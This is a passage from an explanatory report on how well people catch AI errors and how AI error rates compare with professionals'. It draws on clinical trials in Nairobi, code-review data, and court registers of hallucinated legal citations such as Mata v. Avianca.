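Omissions are even harder to catch, because finding one can mean redoing the work. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who read selected passages worked faster but missed more key information than people who searched the full text. AI reviewers also miss omissions. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

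### Aids to checking

Quoting the source is the best-supported way to help people catch errors. People shown three paragraphs from the source article judged answers 28% faster than people shown the full text, with no measurable loss of accuracy. They also caught twice the share of errors that people shown a model's explanation did. For answers that summarised several points, however, people tended to be more accurate with the full article, although this difference could be due to chance.

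Irons and colleagues explain the result with older research on automation. Machines that gather information usually help people, while machines that recommend a decision make people less likely to notice when it is wrong. An explanation that gives the arguments for and against an answer does not recommend a decision. Irons and colleagues cite studies in which such explanations reduced but did not eliminate over-reliance.

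Flagging doubtful answers also helps. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

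The cues would probably help less with real errors. Three other models can easily flag a mistake planted by a researcher, but different language models make many of the same genuine mistakes, so the light could be green when the advice is wrong. The trial also tested the two cues together, so the benefit could have come from either one.

The case for forming one's own answer first is less clear. The experts in *EduPanel* had their own ratings to compare with the AI system's and seldom changed them. When the AI was wrong, they revised 21% of their ratings, and the study classed 17% of those revisions as misdirected, so wrong output misled them only about 4% of the time. But when the AI was right, they adopted a helpful correction in only 16% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors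 had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Answering first seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice, which helps if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI system but does harm if the system is more accurate.

Training alone isn't enough, as the Pakistani trial showed. LSJ's *The Sirens Song of GenAI* describes a study of 28 real law assignments by students who had received guidelines and training on responsible use of AI. Several students followed neither. The students in the study had agreed to let researchers examine their work, so they may have been more careful than their classmates.

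### What people say they do

Researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute conducted the most detailed survey of checking habits, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026). In May 2025, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 American adults, 890 of whom gave usable answers to an open-ended question about whether, why and how they check AI output.

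| What people reported | Share of the 890 answers |
| --- | --- |
| Checking at least sometimes | 75% |
| "Always" checking | 13% |
| Checking rarely or never | 24% |
| Comparing the output with other sources | 25% |
| Checking when something looks suspicious | 11% |

These groups overlap, and people who compare sources may not have mentioned it. Even so, the 75% figure probably overstates how much careful checking goes on. "Checking" could mean anything from reading over an answer to looking up every claim, and people may not want to admit that they don't check. Even "always" can be used loosely, as when one respondent wrote, "I always check if I'm not sure."

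Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only what looks wrong may miss the errors that are hardest to detect. In the Australian experiment, people who were given the model's explanation missed 59% of the errors but felt as sure as everyone else, so their lack of suspicion was a poor guide to what needed checking.

Some people said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. Others said checking would defeat the purpose of using something quick. Professionals give similar reasons. In a 2025 survey by H.-P. Lee and others, cited by Kelley and colleagues, knowledge workers reported checking AI output against other sources but also said lack of time made it hard to think critically at work.

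The survey also asked people to mark phrases in sample notices that they found helpful or unhelpful. Favourable marks outnumbered unfavourable ones by 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes" and by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". Some people wanted to know how to verify the results, which neither phrase explains. The survey measured what people liked, and a notice that people like may not lead them to catch more errors.

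Surveys can show how many people say they check, while most experiments measure how many errors people find when told to check. Irons and colleagues also excluded anyone who didn't appear to use the help provided. The people in their full-article group had therefore opened the source and knew their task was to find errors, but they still missed about a quarter of them. In ordinary use, people who don't check must catch a smaller share.

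### How far the experiments apply to real work

The tasks took an average of 17 minutes in the Australian experiment and 75 in the Pakistani one, too short to show what happens when someone reviews AI output every day for a year. Errors were also far more common than they should be in professional work. They were planted in 30% of the answers in the Australian experiment and in half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group in the Pakistani one. People who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert, so they might catch a smaller share when errors are rare.

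Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. One wrong answer in the Australian experiment placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, which anyone with the article could check in seconds. The radiology trial avoided this problem by using GPT-4's own mistakes, but those of newer models may be harder to spot.

Other differences could make real reviewers better than the experiments suggest. The Australian participants were members of the public paid $12 an hour, with no stake in the result. A doctor or lawyer knows the subject, can ask a colleague, and may face a lawsuit or lose a licence over a serious mistake. None of the trials put participants at that kind of risk, so the trials don't show how much it would improve checking.

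Human review doesn't seem to be enough on its own to catch AI errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

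## Error rates in actual use, compared with professionals' own

Reviewers miss some of an AI system's errors, and professionals make errors too. Many people therefore think an AI system should only have to make fewer errors than a competent professional. Applying this standard requires measuring professionals' error rates as well, and these are often higher than people expect.

### Formulas against experts

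This argument is older than language models. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' informal judgements with fixed formulas for predicting things about people, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. He found that the formula was nearly always at least as accurate. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and came to the same conclusion.

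*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that predictions made by formula were on average about 10% more accurate than those made by experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did in 6% to 16%. One likely reason is that a formula weighs the same facts the same way every time. People are better at collecting information than at combining it.

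Suppose that doctors misdiagnose 100 of every 1,000 patients with some complaint, and a program misdiagnoses 60. A hospital that rejects the program because it makes mistakes accepts 40 extra misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients, and being misdiagnosed by a person instead of a program does not make those patients any better off. Anyone who still prefers the doctors has to argue that the figures are wrong or omit something important.

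Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, someone who knows the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

This research undermines the assumption that an expert's judgement is the safer choice by default, but it doesn't show that language models are better than experts. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and its developers usually haven't fitted it to the outcome the professional wants to predict.

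### MYCIN and the Stanford specialists

MYCIN was a rule-based expert system from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. An early evaluation was hard to interpret because it wasn't blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatments. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, fixed the first of these problems:

1. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases and someone wrote a detailed summary of each.
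2. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the summaries. The researchers added the treatment that each patient had actually received.
3. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
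| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, but only narrowly, with 52 to the best specialist's 50. Ten cases are also too few to estimate an error rate with any precision.

The evaluators rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions, and no one else's were rejected less often, but the evaluators disagreed about what was acceptable. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second drug until tests identified the bacterium, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. In work like this, whether a system makes fewer errors than a professional depends partly on which professionals judge the answers. MYCIN never went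 into routine use, so the study couldn't show whether doctors would have followed its advice or whether their patients would have done better.

### How often people get it wrong

Researchers have measured human error rates in several kinds of professional work, using quite different methods.

| Work | Share with errors | How researchers measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses in Nairobi clinics, without AI | About 35% of visits | Independent physicians rated the written records |
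| Statements in medical journals that cite a source | 25% of citations, including 12% with major errors | Checkers read the cited source to see whether it supported the statement |
| Spreadsheets in use at organisations | 0.8% to 1.8% of cells with formulas | Trained auditors inspected the formulas with the help of software |

The diagnosis figure comes from the study of an AI tool described below, and it depends heavily on what counts as an error. In 2014, Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated that about 5% of American adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year, counting missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis from the evidence available at the time. The Nairobi physicians also counted diagnoses that left out a relevant second condition. An AI system that errs in 15% of cases would be better than the Nairobi baseline but worse than Singh's.

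The figures for journals come from Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge's 2015 meta-analysis of 28 studies, and their 2025 update lowered the total error rate to about 17%. These figures make AI citation errors look less unusual. When Claude Opus 4.5 could search the web, the sources it cited didn't support 29.5% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions. The comparison is rough, because HalluHard's questions are deliberately obscure and journal authors choose what to cite. But a reader who checks citations in AI-written reports and not in journal articles is probably overestimating the journals' accuracy.

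The spreadsheet figures come from an audit of 50 spreadsheets by Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson. Even at these low error rates, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 55% to 84% chance of containing at least one error, if errors occur independently. In a follow-up study, the same researchers found that many of the errors had no effect on the results.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Few studies have measured errors with and without AI in real work. One of the largest took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's work during the visit. The clinician still makes every decision. Whenever the clinician finishes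 an important part of the record, the tool shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can open, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The tool also ran silently for the others, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The rates below are calculated from the published reductions in errors and from the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

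| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool clearly helped, but physicians still found errors in about half of the treatment plans. A green tick from the tool also didn't reliably mean there were no errors. Physicians still found an error in 20.5% of cases where the tool's last signal about the diagnosis was green, or would have been, and in 33.6% of cases where the same was true for treatment.

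The absolute rates are uncertain because the physicians often disagreed. Their agreement about whether a diagnosis or treatment contained an error was only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since they didn't know which group they were rating, this disagreement probably didn't create the difference between the groups. A more serious concern is that they could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care.

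Korom and colleagues also found that installing the tool wasn't enough. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance, and clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

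The study found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began at Penda four days after that study ended. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

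Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. These raw figures are misleading because the groups had different numbers of patients at each clinic. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have prevented a few failures or none.

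Reviewers of 2,000 visits again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The results are easier to reconcile because treatment rarely failed. If physicians find fault with half of the treatment plans at these clinics but treatment fails for only 2% of patients, most of the faults can't be causing a failure within two weeks. Some are harmless, and others may do harm later or in ways the trial didn't count.

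Michigan Public (2026) describes a possible example from the clinics. A clinical officer heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and, after AI Consult checked her work, referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed the defect on any other day. A missed defect might not have caused trouble within 14 days, so the trial's main outcome could easily fail to capture benefits like this one. But a single case can't show how often such benefits occur.

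For the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of the tool's advice that came with red warnings. They judged 92% to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time. At these clinics, people seem to have lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. The review covered only the warnings the tool gave, not the problems it failed to flag.

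Many of the same clinicians probably took part in both studies. If so, some of the control group had already learned from the tool, which would make its benefit look smaller than it was. GPT-4o is also well behind today's best models, so a version using a current model might do better.

### Clinical notes

AI-written notes are used much more widely than tools like AI Consult, but the evidence about their errors is thinner. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot randomised trial in Japan in which a language model drafted notes with a clinician's involvement. Compared with notes clinicians wrote alone, these were better in every respect the researchers rated and no less accurate.

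A larger trial at UCLA the same year, by Paul Lukac and colleagues, randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes or to write notes as usual. In surveys, physicians who used the scribes reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. A survey can't give an error rate per note, and it leaves out any errors the physicians overlooked.

Measuring the error rate of AI-generated notes requires comparing each note with a recording of the visit, and for a fair comparison, clinicians' own notes should be checked the same way. Fox and colleagues found errors in both kinds of note, but in separate studies that defined errors differently, so their results don't show which kind is more accurate.

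### Twice the code, the same share of reversals

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of their work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The researchers measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a program's code that the company usually had someone review before merging.

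| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Over the same period, the share of changes that undid earlier ones (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly. If AI had filled the program with obviously broken code, this share should have risen, so the result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

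An unchanged revert rate is much weaker evidence that the error rate stayed the same. Before anyone reverts a change, they have to notice a problem, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose that 4% of changes used to contain a serious bug and developers found and reverted half of them, a revert rate of 2%. If 6% of changes now contain one and developers find and revert only a third, the rate is still 2%. Something like this could happen at a company where people review less of the code. He and his colleagues acknowledge that revert rates miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code.

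A constant rate also means more errors when output doubles. The number of reverts per developer increased, though by less than the number of changes. Bug fixes increased faster than other work, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones written by AI. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

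Other companies show a similar but smaller decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes made by a person working with AI had no explicit review.

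### Objections to the comparison

An AI system can make fewer errors than a professional and still do more harm, because its errors may be of a different kind. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a professional makes 50 errors costing $100 each, while an AI system makes 10 errors costing $100 each and 10 costing $1,000 each. The professional's errors cost $5,000 in total and the system's cost $11,000. Counting errors by type and severity can reveal this difference. Korom and colleagues did this by listing specific failures, such as a wrong medication or a missing follow-up plan, and found none that was more common with AI Consult.

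A second concern is that thousands of people may use the same model, so one mistake can affect all of them at once. If 1,000 law firms each have to work out a new filing deadline, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong, about 50 will miss the deadline, and there is almost no chance that 100 will. If they all rely on one AI system with a 2% chance of error, the expected number falls to 20, but there is a 2% chance that every firm misses the deadline. Courts and insurers can cope with 50 late filings much more easily than with 1,000.

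Testers can measure this risk by counting shared errors, which are common among language models. Once somebody finds a shared mistake, the developer can correct it for everyone, which would be much faster than retraining thousands of lawyers who each hold a different false belief. But the worst shared failures may be so rare that no affordable test would reveal them.

Machine errors may also be harder to notice, because an AI system writes fluently whether or not it is right. What matters to a client is the number of errors left after review, as in this invented example:

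| | Trainee | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per 1,000 claims | 50 | 30 |
| Share that the reviewer catches | 80% | 50% |
| Errors left per 1,000 claims | 10 | 15 |

The AI system makes fewer errors than the professionals, but more of its errors reach the client. A firm can estimate how often its reviewers catch errors in AI and human drafts by planting errors in both.

All three objections concern things that can be measured, so they are better reasons to measure more carefully than to abandon the comparison. Until someone has measured them for a particular job, a lower average error rate is not enough to show that the AI system is the safer choice. It also matters which professionals the system is compared with. If a tool makes fewer errors than a clinical officer who has no specialist to consult, that is a good reason to use it in that clinic, but not to replace the specialists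 at a teaching hospital.

### Errors nobody noticed and people who chose the tool

A field study can count only the errors that somebody finds, and complaints are a particularly poor guide to them. At Penda, 7.9% of patients whose clinicians had prescribed an inappropriate drug looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that tracked only dissatisfied patients could therefore mistake these errors for good care. Physicians who read the records find many more errors, but not those that depend on a symptom the clinician never asked about or wrote down.

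Field studies also struggle to separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose to use it. In He and colleagues' study, the developers who adopted AI early were already submitting far more code than their colleagues, so the researchers compared each developer's output with their own earlier output. The estimates of the average gain from adopting AI still ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the lower ones could be due to chance. The study of 224 organisations has a similar problem, because the contributors with the lowest review rates at the end of the period already had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before the AI coding tools the study tracks were in use.

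Random assignment solves this problem for access to a tool, but not for use of it. The Kenyan trial measured the effect of giving clinicians AI Consult, but they often disregarded its advice, so the trial can't show how patients would have done if clinicians had always followed it. Comparing clinicians who followed the advice with those who didn't wouldn't settle the question, because those who read the warnings carefully may be more careful in everything else.

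## Court registers, withdrawn reports and false citations

In the field studies, researchers chose a sample of work and looked for errors in it. Most of what the public hears about AI errors, however, comes from cases where a judge, journalist or client happened to notice one. These cases show which errors got past professionals and who bore the consequences.

### Charlotin's register of court decisions

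The best-known register is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists court decisions from around the world about false material produced by generative AI, usually citations. A decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on the false material. An accusation isn't normally enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. He offers a citation checker based on the register, so he may benefit from attention to the problem.

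The register had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it had 2,292, from more than 40 countries, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking.

Most of the people caught in the United States were not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the register on 12 October 2026 and counted the American entries.

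| Who relied on the false material | US entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | About 20 | 1% |

The number of entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had reached 361 for 2026 by the day of the count.

Not every lawyer in the register was punished, because it also includes warnings and orders to explain. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. Where an entry gave a dollar figure, the median was $3,000. The size of a penalty doesn't reliably show how serious the original error was, because courts also consider what the lawyer did next. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

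### Whether the number of cases is falling

Keckley (2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of court cases involving AI errors fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of the fall may be due to delays in recording cases.

Charlotin's register shows how long these delays can be. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the register held 2,203 decisions in October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years. But at the end of December 2025, the register held only about 712 decisions, so roughly 230 older ones must have been added later, raising the count for earlier years by almost a third. The most recent quarters have had the least time to gain late entries, so their counts will tend to be too low.

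The fall could still be real, either because newer models invent fewer cases or because people check more carefully. Judges may also have stopped remarking on false citations now that they see them often. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the register is likely to be incomplete at any time: many false citations go unnoticed, judges who notice them often don't mention them in a decision, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard for outsiders to find.

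### Mata v. Avianca

The case that made the problem famous began as an ordinary injury claim against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers, from the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, used ChatGPT to research their reply. They said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

According to Charlotin, the reply cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, complete with quotations and citations of their own. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations.

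On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm for citing the false cases and then defending them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

The copies couldn't confirm anything, because they came from the same source as the mistake. Searching a court database for *Varghese* would have been a real check. Lawyers were still making similar mistakes three years later. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a brief. A law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented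 and fined him $1,000.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

A firm can require its lawyers to check AI output and still file false citations. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a local lawyer who also signed the filings. In late 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock couldn't find some of the cases the lawyers had cited.

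The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order*, issued on 8 June 2026, identifies six invented cases in three filings, four cited by the city's lawyers and two by Withers's lawyers. Both lead lawyers admitted that they had used AI and hadn't checked the authorities it gave them. Both local lawyers admitted that they hadn't reviewed the filings that carried their signatures, and neither knew that their colleague was using AI.

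The city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, was a partner in a Texas firm that avoided general chatbots and had bought software built for legal research. In 2025 the firm had adopted a policy requiring its lawyers to verify the software's output independently. Williams told the court that most of the professional courses she took that year had covered AI, and that the software was designed for the places where her firm usually practised, which didn't include Mississippi. When the judge expressed concern about this, she said the software was supposed to cover the region. The judge found that she had deliberately disregarded the policy, had known that the software wasn't designed for Mississippi law, and had acted in bad faith.

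The city's lawyer also pointed out that her statements of the law were correct, although the cases cited for them did not exist. The judge gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama court that had called such a result a "stroke of pure luck". Many philosophers would similarly deny that she knew the law on those points if the invented cases were her only basis for them.

| Lawyer | Fine | Other penalties |
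| --- | --- | --- |
| City's lead lawyer | $3,500 | Removed from the case and barred from new ones in the district for two years |
| Withers's lead lawyer | $2,500 | The same, plus a course on AI and legal ethics |
| Each local lawyer | $1,000 | Disqualified from the case |

The judge referred all four to their professional bodies. Withers's lead lawyer, who worked alone and had no policy on AI, had apologised to her in person in January 2026. In March, the same lawyer filed two documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her separately.

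These mistakes also harmed the clients. The court had cancelled the trial planned for March, and removing the lawyers left both sides without representation. Withers had until 7 August to find a new lawyer or tell the court he would represent himself. If he did neither, he would lose the case without a trial.

*Withers* shows that a specialised tool and a written policy don't help if a senior lawyer ignores the policy. It can't show how often such policies fail. When a policy leads someone to catch an invented case before filing, no judge writes a decision about it, so a register of court decisions will leave out almost all the policies that worked.

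### Reports sold to clients

Consulting firms have had similar failures. Raconteur, a business publication, describes three.

| Firm | Report | Reported faults | Basis for the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte Australia | A report on Australia's welfare system | Three invented citations and an invented quotation from a judge | The firm paid a partial refund in October 2025 |
| Deloitte Canada | A C$1.6 million health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least four citations of sources that don't exist | Reporting by *The Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, in November 2025 |
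| EY Canada | A 2025 report on fraud in loyalty programmes | 16 of 27 citations of sources that don't exist, and four more that "may not exist online" | An investigation by GPTZero, an AI-detection company |

The refund suggests that Deloitte Australia accepted some fault. The claims about the two Canadian reports come from outsiders, and Raconteur quotes no response from either firm.

GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it gains from publicity about cases like EY's. Anyone can test its claims about the citations by looking for the sources. Its other main claim, that there is a 72% chance that AI wrote the whole report, is much harder to test because it depends on the accuracy of the company's own software. A nonexistent source is a defect whether a person or an AI invented it, so a client can complain about one without first establishing whether AI wrote the report.

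We can infer very little from three cases about how often consultants make such errors. Raconteur cites a survey by the Management Consultancies Association, a British trade body, in which 76% of member firms said they used AI for research. When so many firms use it, three public failures could mean that errors are rare or that few people look for them. An opposing lawyer has strong reason to look for errors in a court brief, but a confidential report may go only to a client who trusts the firm.

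### Invented references in journals

Journals publish so many references that researchers can count false ones systematically instead of waiting for complaints. Raconteur reports a study in *The Lancet* that found the frequency of invented references in biomedical papers rose twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026, when 56.9 of every 10,000 papers contained them. Another study estimated that major research repositories published 146,932 invented references in 2025, and that 2% of all references in papers on the Social Science Research Network were invented.

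Raconteur doesn't explain how either study identified the references. Counting this many almost certainly requires software that looks each one up, and such software can mistake an obscure or mistyped reference for an invented one. Such errors could inflate a total such as 146,932, but they can't easily explain a twelvefold rise. Even if every reference flagged in 2023 was a false alarm, the same false-alarm rate in 2026 would account for only a twelfth of the later figure.

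The *Lancet* figure is also a share of papers, while the other study's 2% is a share of references. If a biomedical paper has 40 references on average and each affected paper contains one invented reference, the *Lancet* figure means that about 0.014% of references are invented, less than a hundredth of the other study's rate. Journals' editing and peer review, or differences between medicine and social science, may explain some of the difference. But its size suggests that the studies also had different standards for calling a reference invented.

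According to the *Lancet* figures, invented references are still far less common than ordinary misreporting, which affects about 17% of citations in medical journals. But when a reference is invented, the reader can't consult the source to find out what it really says, as they could with a misreported one.

### More users, older models and slow publication

The rise in false citations in journals seems to contradict the retest in which new models had almost stopped inventing academic sources. Other tests also find very low rates of invention. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested models on questions about Thai law and had them cite sections of statutes from memory. It reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. By the rule of three, the model's true rate of invented citations on similar questions is probably below 0.05%.

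Both findings can be true, because the number of invented references depends on how many people use AI and how often it fails. In a hypothetical example, older models put an invented reference in 10% of the papers they help write, and newer models do so in 0.5%.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers written with an older model | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Papers written with a newer model | 0 | 300,000 |
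| Papers with an invented reference | 2,000 | 11,500 |
| Share of AI-assisted papers with one | 10% | 2.9% |

The number of affected papers rises almost sixfold, even though the share of AI-assisted papers with an invented reference falls by more than two thirds. People who still use older models wrote 10,000 of the 11,500 affected papers.

The 33 models in *NitiBench+* invented 19,815 citations. Most of these named laws that don't exist, and two small models from Nvidia produced most of those. A newer model isn't always better. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting requests. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than earlier models had. Newer models also gave more citations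 per document, so even a constant error rate would have produced more false ones.

By the time an AI error appears in a published record, many professionals have already replaced the model that produced it. A paper published in early 2026 may have been written a year or more earlier, with whatever model its author was using then. Courts are faster, but in *Withers* the sanctions for false filings made in late 2025 did not come until June 2026.

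### No denominator

Charlotin's register can't be used to work out an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. In January 2026, when the register had 719 cases, Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) noted that they might be a tiny share of American litigation. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that 41,377 civil cases in 89 federal districts involved a self-represented party in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases, which is 62% more than in 2019. The 885 self-represented Americans in the register would equal about 2% of that one year's cases, though they come from several years and include people in state courts.

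Self-represented people could file false citations less often than that 2% suggests, because the register covers many more cases than those 41,377, or much more often, because many false citations go unnoticed.

The register can't be used to rank AI products by reliability either. The Straits Times writes that the register's data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. But Vaquill found that courts had named the tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers. About 57 of those 117 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT could appear more often simply because more people use it. Tests are better evidence that specialised tools are more reliable. Demir cites one in which legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to 17% to 33% of questions, compared with at least 58% for general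 models in an earlier study.

### Errors that are easy to look up

The record also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A judge can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to discover that a brief misrepresents it. Outdated law is even harder to spot and rarely appears in the register. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (July 2026) reports that the register listed about 1,500 instances of invented case law and just over 30 of outdated advice.

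Invented citations outnumber misrepresented cases by two to one in the court analysis, but when Claude Opus 4.5 answered HalluHard's research questions with web search, unsupported claims outnumbered faulty references by about four to one. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that courts miss many misrepresentations.

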